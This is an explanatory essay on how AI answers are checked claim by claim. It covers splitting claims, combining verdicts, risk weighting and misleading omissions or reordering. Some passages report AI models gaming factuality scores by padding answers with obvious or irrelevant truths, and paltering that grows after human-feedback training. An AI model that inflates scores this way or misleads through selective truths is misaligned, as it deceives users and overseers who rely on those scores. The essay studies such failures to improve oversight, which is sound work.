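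The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking it cost about $85 and took an hour and 40 minutes of labour. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography to check more than twice as many facts against Wikipedia. Some of the gap comes from using three annotators, and some from having to search several pages instead of one known source.

Even so, the annotators could not find enough evidence to judge 29% of the claims true or false. Another 9%, such as statements about what the government ought to do, could not be true or false at all.

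Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding the evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave two more annotators a sample of 50 claims, each with the passage that had decided the original verdict. All three labels agreed on 94% of the claims. The sample is small, and the passage may steer people towards the verdict it was chosen to support. But agreement was lower, at 78%, in the other audit, where the judges had to work through ten search results, which also suggests that finding the evidence is the harder part.

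The length of a claim is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. "The test costs $40 per patient" and "The test finds 90 of every 100 cases" are about the same length. A doctor can check the first against a price list in a minute. To check the second, she needs a study of this test in patients like hers, and she must be able to recognise such a study.

### Mixed results from automated checkers

Automated claim checkers provide indirect evidence. Researchers can run them on thousands of texts, both whole and split, and compare the verdicts with human labels. The results conflict. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites one system, ProgramFC, that became more accurate by turning complicated claims into simpler questions, but it also cites work in which splitting claims too finely did harm.

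*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into separate facts had almost no effect on how well GPT-4 checked them. The researchers tested this on ten collections of claims, most of them single sentences written by AI, each paired with a document that might support it. They split each claim into facts, usually two to four, and a claim passed only if the document supported every fact. GPT-4's score, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of checking about 13,000 claims rose from $107 to $212. Of seven smaller checkers, four improved by at most 1.2 points and three got worse by up to 3.3.

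These claims were already short, and the checker had the right document. A model that can read a sentence with three facts doesn't gain much from reading them one at a time. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be needed to find the evidence, which was the difficult part for Niwa and colleagues' annotators.

Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why splitting helped in some studies and hurt in others. They describe a trade-off between the accuracy gained from simpler claims and the noise added by splitting. Faulty splits are one source of noise, though probably a small one with good methods, since Kartáč and colleagues found that correcting them barely changed the average score. The extra verdicts are another source, because each one could be wrong.

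Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 15% of true sentences that each contain three facts. Now suppose it checks each fact separately, wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, and rejects a sentence when any fact fails. It will still wrongly reject about 14% of the true sentences (1 − 0.95³), assuming the errors are independent. So the checker's error rate on single facts has to be about a third of its error rate on whole sentences for separate checking to do as well on true sentences.

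Any gain from checking smaller pieces should come from catching false sentences. When Magomere and colleagues examined their checker's mistakes, they found that it often accepted a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. Checking each part separately should prevent that.

The best size for a piece also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on claims of the size that FActScore's method produces. The paper's own method, DyDecomp, trains a small program to choose a size that suits a given checker. DyDecomp later did badly on long answers in Magomere and colleagues' tests, so a size that suits one checker and one kind of text can evidently fail on another.

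Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge whether programs it had written were correct. When the programs were split, its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on the other. But most of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected every program would have scored even higher. Splitting may simply have made GPT-4 more likely to call any program wrong, an effect that support theory predicts in people.

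### Matching each piece with its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested the role of evidence more directly. They split complicated rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news into about three smaller claims each. Three doctoral students then labelled each smaller claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

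A language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, and the researchers varied the input it received. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a checker finds the true and the false rumours without confusing them.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Small claims, each followed by all the evidence | 0.581 |
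| Small claims, each with only its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each followed by all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with only its own evidence | 0.627 |

Only the last row clearly improved on the first, by 0.0625. That gain required giving the model both the right evidence for each small claim and the students' verdicts on those claims, so people had already done most of the checking. Matching evidence without the verdicts scored lower than not splitting at all.

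On two other collections of claims, the researchers had no matching evidence or human verdicts to give the model. Splitting lowered its score by 0.0672 on the collection covering many subjects and by 0.0113 on the one about COVID-19, though the second drop could be chance. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only with matching evidence and reliable verdicts. The second row of the table is a small exception, where splitting with neither scored slightly higher than leaving the rumour whole.

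The researchers also replaced the students' verdicts with a program's guesses, which were often wrong. With matching evidence, the F1 score was 0.596, which may mean that much of the gain remained. With all the evidence repeated after each claim, the score fell to 0.434. One explanation is that wrong verdicts on pieces are easier for the model to detect with precise evidence than with many articles. The scores with guessed verdicts come from a smaller test set and varied from run to run, so the exact differences are unreliable.

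Niwa and colleagues found a related pattern in how well six models use evidence. When the models received the passage that decided each claim, their scores were within 0.08 of one another. When they had to find the relevant material in up to ten pages, the gap between the best and worst scores grew to 0.25. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored almost as well when choosing among pages as when reading one. Matching evidence to claims in advance may therefore matter less for stronger checkers.

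### From programs to people

Some of these lessons should apply to people. The more verdicts a person gives, the more chances there are for error. A person can also accept a whole sentence after confirming half of it. If the doctor finds a leaflet saying that the new test needs one blood sample, she may accept all of sentence 3, including the claim that the result comes within a day. The human audits suggest that people, like programs, do best when they have the right passage in front of them. Akhter and colleagues do not settle whether showing fact-checkers verdicts on small claims would help them or just give them more to read.

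The best size for a piece is unlikely to be the same for people as for programs, because it depends on how a program was trained and probably on what a person already knows. Most people can easily hold four facts from one sentence in working memory, so MiniCheck's result may hold for people reading short sentences. It is weak evidence about ten-sentence answers, where a reader has far more to keep track of.

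Costs also differ greatly. Splitting added less than a cent per claim to the cost of using GPT-4, while each human check in the Japanese study cost $2.50. A company might reasonably split everything for an automated checker in the hope of a tiny gain, but it would need a much better reason to do the same for human checkers.

People also remember what they have just read, whereas a program can start afresh with every claim. The judges in the summary study got faster as they learned the story. But memory can also create a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of the whole answer affects how they rate its claims. Niwa and colleagues found something similar in four smaller models when they showed them the full answer along with each claim. One of these models, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with the deciding passage. That rose to 93% when it also saw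 the question and the full answer, even though it had been told to judge only the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected.

Hiding the answer from a human judge might prevent this, but it would remove context she needs to understand the claim. One compromise, which none of these studies tested, is to let her read the source before the AI's answer.

The claims that matter most may also be harder to check. Only a quarter of the claims in the Japanese study directly answered the user's question. All six models were less accurate on those claims than on supporting details, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear for only three models. If people have the same weakness, an overseer could judge most claims correctly and still misjudge the ones that answer the user's question.

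## Turning many small verdicts into one

Once an overseer has a verdict on every claim, she still has to decide whether the whole answer is good enough. The rule she uses to combine the verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. The hospital's screening answer, for example, scored 0.9 under one rule and failed under another.

### Four rules and what they assume

Suppose an answer has *n* claims. For each claim, let *v* be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let *w* be a weight for how much the claim matters.

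| Rule | Result for the whole answer | Assumption about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n* | Every claim matters equally, and true claims make up for false ones |
| Every claim must pass | *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ | One false claim ruins the answer |
| Weighted average | (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) | Some claims matter more, but true claims still make up for false ones |
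| Final human judgment | No formula | A person can see how the claims affect one another and weigh them sensibly |

FActScore uses the first rule. Min and colleagues preferred it to the strict second rule because they wanted to compare AI systems, and the strict rule gives the same score of zero to a biography that is 67% correct and one that is 10% correct. The strict rule makes more sense when the reader will act on every claim, as with instructions for taking a medicine.

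A final human judgment is the most flexible way to combine the verdicts, and the Mediating Assessments Protocol ends with one. But in research on hiring and admissions, formulas usually combined information better than people did.

### Twenty claims and an imperfect checker

Checkers' mistakes affect the rules for combining verdicts very differently. Suppose an answer has 20 claims. The checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and misses 20% of false ones, and its errors are independent.

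If every claim must pass, a flawless answer passes only if the checker accepts all 20 claims. The probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the checker rejects 64% of flawless answers. An answer with one false claim passes only if the checker misses that claim and accepts the other 19. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 8%, so the checker rejects 92% of these answers. If half of all answers were flawless and half had one false claim, about 41% of the rejected answers would be flawless.

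Averaging avoids these mass rejections but makes a single false claim hard to detect. A flawless answer has an expected score of 0.95, and an answer with one false claim has an expected score of (19 × 0.95 + 0.2) / 20, or 0.9125. The gap is 0.0375, but each score has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If an overseer compared one answer of each kind, the flawless one would score higher only 58% of the time. The two would tie 24% of the time, and the flawed one would score higher 18% of the time.

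She could set a minimum average score, but this is the same as allowing a certain number of failed claims.

| Failed claims allowed | Flawless answers rejected | Answers with one false claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 92% |
| 1 | 26% | 55% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% |

No row in the table is good enough for deciding whether to trust a single answer. For the strict rule to reject only 5% of flawless answers, the checker would have to wrongly reject no more than about one true claim in 390. The strict rule also rejects flawless answers more often when they are longer. With this checker, it would reject 40% of those with 10 claims and 87% of those with 40.

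Averaging works much better for comparing AI systems. If one system always wrote flawless answers and another made exactly one error in each, each system's mean score over 100 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the gap of 0.0375 between the systems would be obvious.

### Shared errors and second opinions

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the checker uses an outdated reference for one answer in ten, rejects half of the true claims in those answers, and makes no other wrongful rejections. It still wrongly rejects 5% of true claims overall, but the strict rule now rejects only about 10% of flawless answers, because the mistakes fall on fewer answers. Averages become less reliable, as the standard deviation of a flawless answer's score triples to about 0.15.

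Shared leniency is more dangerous. Suppose an answer has three false claims and a checker misses each one 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the checker misses all three less than 1% of the time. If one favourable impression makes it miss all three together, that happens 20% of the time. Showing a checker the whole answer can create such an impression, as it apparently did with LLM-jp-4.

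An average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues compared automated checkers on biographies written by ChatGPT, which human evaluators had scored at 58.3%. A checker that used ChatGPT gave 65.1%, and one that combined a small LLaMA model with a second method gave 58.7%. Yet the ChatGPT checker was more accurate on individual facts. Most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected, whereas the other checker made both kinds of mistake in similar numbers. An overseer who wants to know which claims are wrong should prefer the ChatGPT checker here, even though its overall score is further off.

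Claims that share evidence can be judged together. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) links claims and retrieved passages in a single probability model. In its example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it more strongly, which gives the claim a 32% chance of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the chance to 59%. The program counts a claim as supported if it is more likely true than false, then takes a plain average of these verdicts, so it improves the verdicts without changing how they are combined.

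Repeated ratings help more directly. Suppose three checkers with the original error rates judge every claim independently, and the majority decides. The majority wrongly rejects 0.7% of true claims and misses 10.4% of false ones. Under the strict rule, the checkers then reject 14% of flawless answers instead of 64%, and still reject 91% of answers with one false claim. This takes 60 verdicts instead of 20, and the extra verdicts add nothing if all three checkers rely on the same faulty source.

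A majority vote isn't always the best way to use several raters. In the Japanese fact-checking study, Niwa and colleagues let one annotator who had found decisive evidence override two who had not found enough. They used a majority vote when some annotators judged a claim supported and others judged it refuted. Letting one annotator override the others makes sense when evidence is hard to find, but it lets one person's misreading settle a claim.

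The person who makes the final decision can provide a second opinion with less work by rechecking only the rejected claims. In the 20-claim example, a flawless answer has one rejected claim on average. If she makes errors as often as the checker but independently of it, and fails an answer only when she agrees with at least one rejection, she fails about 5% of flawless answers. But she fails only 66% of answers with one false claim, because she never sees the claims the checker wrongly accepted and sometimes accepts a claim it rightly rejected.

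### One wrong dose and nine correct dates

So far, every false claim has counted equally. Suppose a vet asks an AI about a drug, and the answer contains nine correct publication dates and one wrong dose. Its average score is 0.9, the same as it would be with one wrong date and the right dose, although only the wrong dose could kill an animal.

VETSCORE, Kartáč and colleagues' method for scoring veterinary answers, weights claims by risk. A language model rates how much harm could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). It gives this rating whether or not the claim is true. The weight is the rating raised to the power 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. If the dose is rated 5 and each date 1, the answer scores 9 / (9 + 49.6), or 0.15.

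That low score depends heavily on the exponent. If the ratings themselves were the weights, the answer would score 9/14, or 0.64. The researchers picked 2.426 so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common. This choice is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much worse a wrong dose is.

Weighting claims by risk also adds a second, less reliable judgment. Three veterinary experts or students judged each of 4,986 claims. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 on whether the cited excerpts supported a claim and 0.46 on how harmful an error would be.

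The benefit of risk ratings depended on the type of score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, they raised the correlation with scores based on human ratings from 0.67 to 0.74 when the score was the total risk in unsupported claims. When the score was a fraction between 0 and 1, adding the ratings slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.76 for single passages. An overseer deciding how urgently to review a passage might therefore gain more from risk ratings than one who wants a percentage.

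When the same model gave one overall risk-adjusted score, the correlation was much lower, at 0.46. But this comparison favours splitting, because Kartáč and colleagues used their own formula to calculate the human scores from verdicts on separate claims. They did not ask the experts for overall judgments, so the results can't show whether the formula matches what a vet would conclude from the whole passage.

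A simpler approach is to label some claims as vital and judge the answer on those. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers to 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers, made a version of each with the most important fact falsified, and labelled the claims by importance. The figures below are for questions with a single correct answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system.

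| Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |

The plain average fell by only six points when the answer to the user's question was wrong. The strict rule, applied only to vital claims, was much more sensitive to this error, but it also failed 45% of the original answers. Some of those answers probably contained real errors, so 45% isn't a false-alarm rate.

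The 20-claim example shows why this combination is promising. Suppose 4 of the 20 claims are vital (close to the average for the original answers in this test) and only those must pass. The checker then rejects 19% of flawless answers instead of 64%, and still rejects 83% of answers with one false vital claim. It ignores errors in the other 16 claims, so the method depends on labeling the vital claims correctly.

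Labelling is harder for open-ended requests. In a biography, it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their job, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital. The strict rule was also worse at separating original answers to these requests from falsified versions, failing 53% of the originals and 74% of the falsified versions. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues leave open how to set numerical weights, and suggest that they may depend on the topic and on what users want.

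Niwa and colleagues had people label importance instead. By their counts, 22% of the claims that directly answered the question were false, as were 22% of the supporting claims, excluding claims the annotators could not judge true or false. Weighting direct answers more heavily would therefore barely have changed the overall share of true claims, though it could greatly change the score of any single answer.

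The labels made more difference to the ranking of automated checkers. The overall accuracies of the four best were within half a percentage point of one another. Claude Sonnet 5 was nominally first, at 74.6%, but on claims that directly answered the question it came last of the four, at 67.0%, against 69.7% to 71.0% for the others. Someone choosing among these four by overall accuracy could therefore pick the one that is least accurate on the claims where errors matter most.

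Weights can also apply to the facts an answer should include. Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. They rescaled both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and added them to get the fact's weight. They found that AI models covered the few most important facts better than the full set, so an unweighted completeness score can understate how well an answer serves a reader who needs only the essentials.

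### Padding an answer with easy truths

Averaging also lets a writer raise the score without fixing anything. If someone added ten obvious truths to the hospital answer, such as that the blood test is a medical test, its score would rise from 9/10 to 19/20, and the price would still be wrong. Importance weights reduce this effect but don't remove it. Ten more correct dates would raise the score of the answer with the wrong dose from 0.15 to 0.28.

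Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained small language models to exploit this weakness. A Mistral model's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54%. A version trained to write obvious statements scored 83%, and one trained to repeat easy facts scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82% when trained to state the obvious.

Their correction, CORE, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It scores each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only what is true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists. It then picks the set of claims with the highest total score in which no claim implies another. If a biography says that a man is a footballer, plays in a league and belongs to a squad, CORE should not count all three separately.

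With this filter, the Mistral model's ordinary biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored less than 1%. The filter can also change scores for ordinary text. On medical questions, it lowered the normal score from 83% to 71%.

Another common correction rewards answers for containing enough true claims. VeriScore combines precision, *P*, with a rough measure of completeness, *R*. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by an expected number, *K*, with a maximum of 1. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains, the final score is their harmonic mean:

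*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This stops a model from getting a high score with one safe sentence. If *K* is 20, a single true claim has a precision of 1 but an *F*₁ of only about 0.1. But the formula can increase the reward for padding. The hospital answer has a precision of 0.9 and an *R* of 9/20, which gives an *F*₁ of 0.6. Adding ten obvious truths raises precision, *R* and *F*₁ to 0.95, because true claims of any kind count toward *K*, whether or not they are relevant.

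Padding matters more when a company trains a model on the score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Llama model for precision and for other qualities, and measured the effects on six sets of questions. The last column shows GPT-4o's comparison of each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| What training rewarded | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Trained model preferred |
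|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row has the best factual scores and the least popular answers. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

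Adding a reward for overall quality, judged by a language model, largely solved the problem and lowered precision by less than two points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a reward that combines precision, coverage of a checklist of facts and overall quality. These corrections bring back a holistic judgment to catch what the claim scores miss. No people checked the results in the Llama study, so its last column shows only what GPT-4o preferred.

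The strict rule removes the incentive to pad, because extra true claims can't make up for a false one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This cut the rate of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward based on VeriScore. Scores on a general test of answer quality fell by 1.4% with the strict reward and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward.

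A model could also earn the strict reward by writing almost nothing. The researchers discouraged this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and its long answers kept nearly as many correct claims as before.

The strict rule may not explain the whole result, because the two rewards also differed in other ways. The strict checker read the whole answer at once instead of splitting it, and it penalised only contradictions, whereas VeriScore also penalises claims it finds no support for. Still, a rule that is too harsh for accepting or rejecting one answer may work well in training. In the 20-claim example, flawless answers pass the strict test nearly five times as often as answers with one false claim, so over thousands of answers a model would still learn to avoid errors.

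## True claims that mislead together: omission, order and emphasis

Every rule for combining verdicts applies only to the claims on the list. An answer can therefore get a perfect score and still cause a bad decision because of what it omits or what it leads a reader to believe.

### A hospital answer with nothing false in it

Suppose the AI corrects the price in sentence 8 of the hospital's screening answer to the true figure of $60. All ten claims are now true, so factual precision rises from 0.9 to 1, and the answer passes even if every claim must pass. But the answer still omits the false-alarm rate, so the hospital wouldn't learn that most positive results will be false alarms.

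The correction improved the answer, but it also removed the only item on the claim-by-claim judge's list that gave her a reason to hesitate.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three ways to mislead someone. A person can say something false, leave out something relevant, or use true statements to create a false impression, which the paper calls paltering. The hospital answer omits false alarms. Its two survival figures have the same effect as paltering, because both are true but together they suggest that screening keeps people alive.

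In one of their experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or lie that there had been none, and 55% of them lied. Others could either admit the problems or reply, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5°F. Of these, 71% chose the misleading reply, even though it offered a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for the lie. Participants also rated the misleading reply as much more ethical than the lie.

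One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who handled the data for this paper, three of the four say she didn't help collect data for the car experiment, and the fourth didn't know.

A fact-checker who split the seller's reply into claims would find them all true. The problem appears only when someone compares the reply with the buyer's question.

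The car sellers misled on purpose, but *When intents to educate can misinform* argues that people can also palter without wanting to deceive or realising that they are being misleading. An overseer can therefore reject a misleading answer without working out what the AI intended. Training on human judgments may make the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated the harm from several kinds of misleading language and found that paltering became more harmful after training on human feedback.

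### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A judge can spot an omission only by comparing the answer with something fuller. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested four ways for a language model to do this. The model saw a question, a reference answer and another answer to judge. It had to decide whether the reference supported that answer fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The four designs gave the model different instructions:

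- **Split the answer:** list the answer's claims and check each against the reference.
- **Holistic:** judge the answer as a whole, using a short rubric that includes correctness and completeness.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** make and check both lists.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three collections and gave the judges two answers to each question, an exact copy of the reference answer and a faulty answer. Under every design, the judges accepted at least 94% of the exact copies. ASQA contains ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. For both, Zhang made the faulty answer by keeping only the first half of the correct answers. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong, and its faulty answers were incorrect ones, typically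 common misconceptions.

The table shows the percentage of faulty answers that each judge labelled correctly. Zhang ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the designs.

| Questions | Judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
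| ASQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5 | 99.0 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
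| TruthfulQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0 | 89.0 | – | – |

Across all the ASQA answers, including the exact copies, holistic judging was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than splitting the answer. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate than holistic judging. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 56.5% when it split the answer, 72% when it judged holistically and 93.25% when it split the reference. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 50%.

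One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The faulty answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 split this answer into claims, it marked the answer fully supported, because the only claim on its list was true. When it judged the answer as a whole or split the reference instead, it flagged the missing arch date.

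Splitting both the answer and the reference did worse on ASQA than splitting the reference alone, although both designs asked the judge to list the missing claims. Perhaps a long list of confirmed claims made the judge more lenient, but the experiment didn't test this. Splitting both also used 71–74% more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost) than holistic judging, while splitting the reference alone used 28–29% more.

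The result was different on TruthfulQA because a misconception appears in the answer itself. Splitting the answer did at least as well as holistic judging with every judge, and clearly better with Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. One question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the faulty answer was "the right side". Opus 4.6 rejected the faulty answer after splitting it, but called it partly supported when judging holistically.

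### How much the comparison proves

The holistic instructions asked judges to consider completeness, but the instructions for splitting the answer did not. Zhang tested whether this difference explained the gap by rewriting the instructions and trying them on 50 ASQA answers. Even when the splitting instructions asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", Opus 4.6 scored 78% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 76%. Both scored at least 88% with the holistic versions, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap for those two judges. The test did not include GPT-4.1 or Gemini Flash Lite, which had the largest gaps.

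The labels are a more serious weakness. Zhang's procedure labelled every half-answer incomplete, and splitting the reference directs the judge to look for exactly that kind of gap. To see whether a person would agree, Zhang checked by hand whether 60 of the answers were factually correct. Ten were ASQA half-answers, and Zhang considered nine of them fully supported. For example, one question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The half-answer gave the correct date and left out when Congress had passed the amendment, which nobody had asked about.

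By this looser standard, the designs ranked in the opposite order. Under the original labels, Opus 4.6 judged 59 of the 60 answers correctly when it split the reference, 55 when it judged holistically and 53 when it split the answer. Under Zhang's labels, the figures were 50, 52 and 54, in the same order. The ranking also reversed for GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. Holistic judging and splitting the answer differ by only one or two answers, and those differences depend on the labels of one person who may have known the judges' verdicts.

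Splitting the reference can also be too strict for ordinary answers. Zhang had two Claude models answer 50 ASQA questions in their own words, and assumed without checking that all 100 answers were complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Some of the answers probably did leave out something important, but a hospital would soon stop using a check that rejected two-thirds of its AI's answers for missing details.

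The main experiment shows that a judge who lists only an answer's claims tends to miss what the answer leaves out. No people judged the answers, and most of the ASQA omissions that Zhang labelled by hand were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how well any design finds the omissions that would change a reader's decision.

### When the missing fact changes the story

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines omissions that do change what readers believe. It studies news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article is largely about public concern that the operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

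To label 6,000 previews, Li and colleagues had a language model describe what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article. The model labeled a preview misleading if the two descriptions differed substantially. The researchers kept only previews to which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gave the same label, and half of those were misleading. Three people checked the labels in the test set and agreed with more than 94% of them.

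The researchers then gave other models both the preview and the article. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, correctly accepted 95% of the fair previews but caught only 42% of the misleading ones. A much larger version, with 235 billion parameters, caught 76%. So a model can fail to notice that a preview omits important facts even when it has the full article. The misses are more worrying because the researchers had already removed the previews that the two labelling models disagreed on, and those were probably the harder cases.

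The small model did much better after Li and colleagues trained it to compare the two accounts before deciding. It caught 88% of the misleading previews but wrongly flagged 16% of the fair ones.

Important facts can also disappear when AI systems summarise one another's work. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents discussing moral dilemmas and news issues. Each agent began with some of the relevant facts, and after each round the researchers recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' replies. GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts gave a misleading picture in 31% of the moral dilemmas and 34% of the news issues after one round, and in 64.5% and 58.4% after three rounds.

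The agents tended to keep general statements and lose specific details, including conditions and exceptions, though nobody had told them to hide anything. An overseer who checked the surviving facts one at a time could find them all true. Only GPT-5 judged whether the overall picture was misleading, so it is unknown how often people would also find it misleading.

### The same events in a different order

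Changing the order of events can also mislead, even when nothing is missing. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example. In the true story, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged version contains the same events, but Amy goes out with John before Mike is violent, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

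MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, broke each summary into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model turned them into a smooth story in the new order. Each summary had four false versions, ranging from heavily to lightly shuffled. People who checked 200 of these versions found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

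Automated evaluators then scored the true and false summaries against the original book text or television script. The figures below show how often an evaluator would score a true summary above a false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Heavily shuffled | Lightly shuffled | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
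| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did much better when it read the whole summary, which suggests that the splitting caused the failure. But its score of 64.2% was still poor, and reading the whole summary was the best existing method the researchers tested. Today's much stronger models might do better with that method. FActScore would still miss true claims that mislead together, even with a stronger model, because it checks each fact separately.

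It is debatable whether these false summaries contain only true claims. A story in which the outing comes before the violence makes a false claim about the order of events, and a more careful list of claims would include it. Magomere and colleagues' procedure for extracting claims is designed to preserve relationships such as causes and comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it.

DoveScore, the researchers' own method, does check time order. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is

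score = *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*

where *α* is the share of facts that are events, *E* is the share of events that are correct, *D* is the share of descriptions that are correct, and *O* is the share of pairs of events in the right order.

The formula helps explain why small changes are hard to catch. Suppose a summary has five events and five descriptions, all correct, but two neighbouring events are the wrong way round. One of the ten pairs of events is in the wrong order, so *O* is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. If the order is right but one description is wrong, the score is 0.9. A wrong eye colour would therefore lower the score twice as much as a swap that shifts blame to the victim. DoveScore counts how many pairs are out of order but doesn't weight them by importance.

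### Six true facts and a sales target

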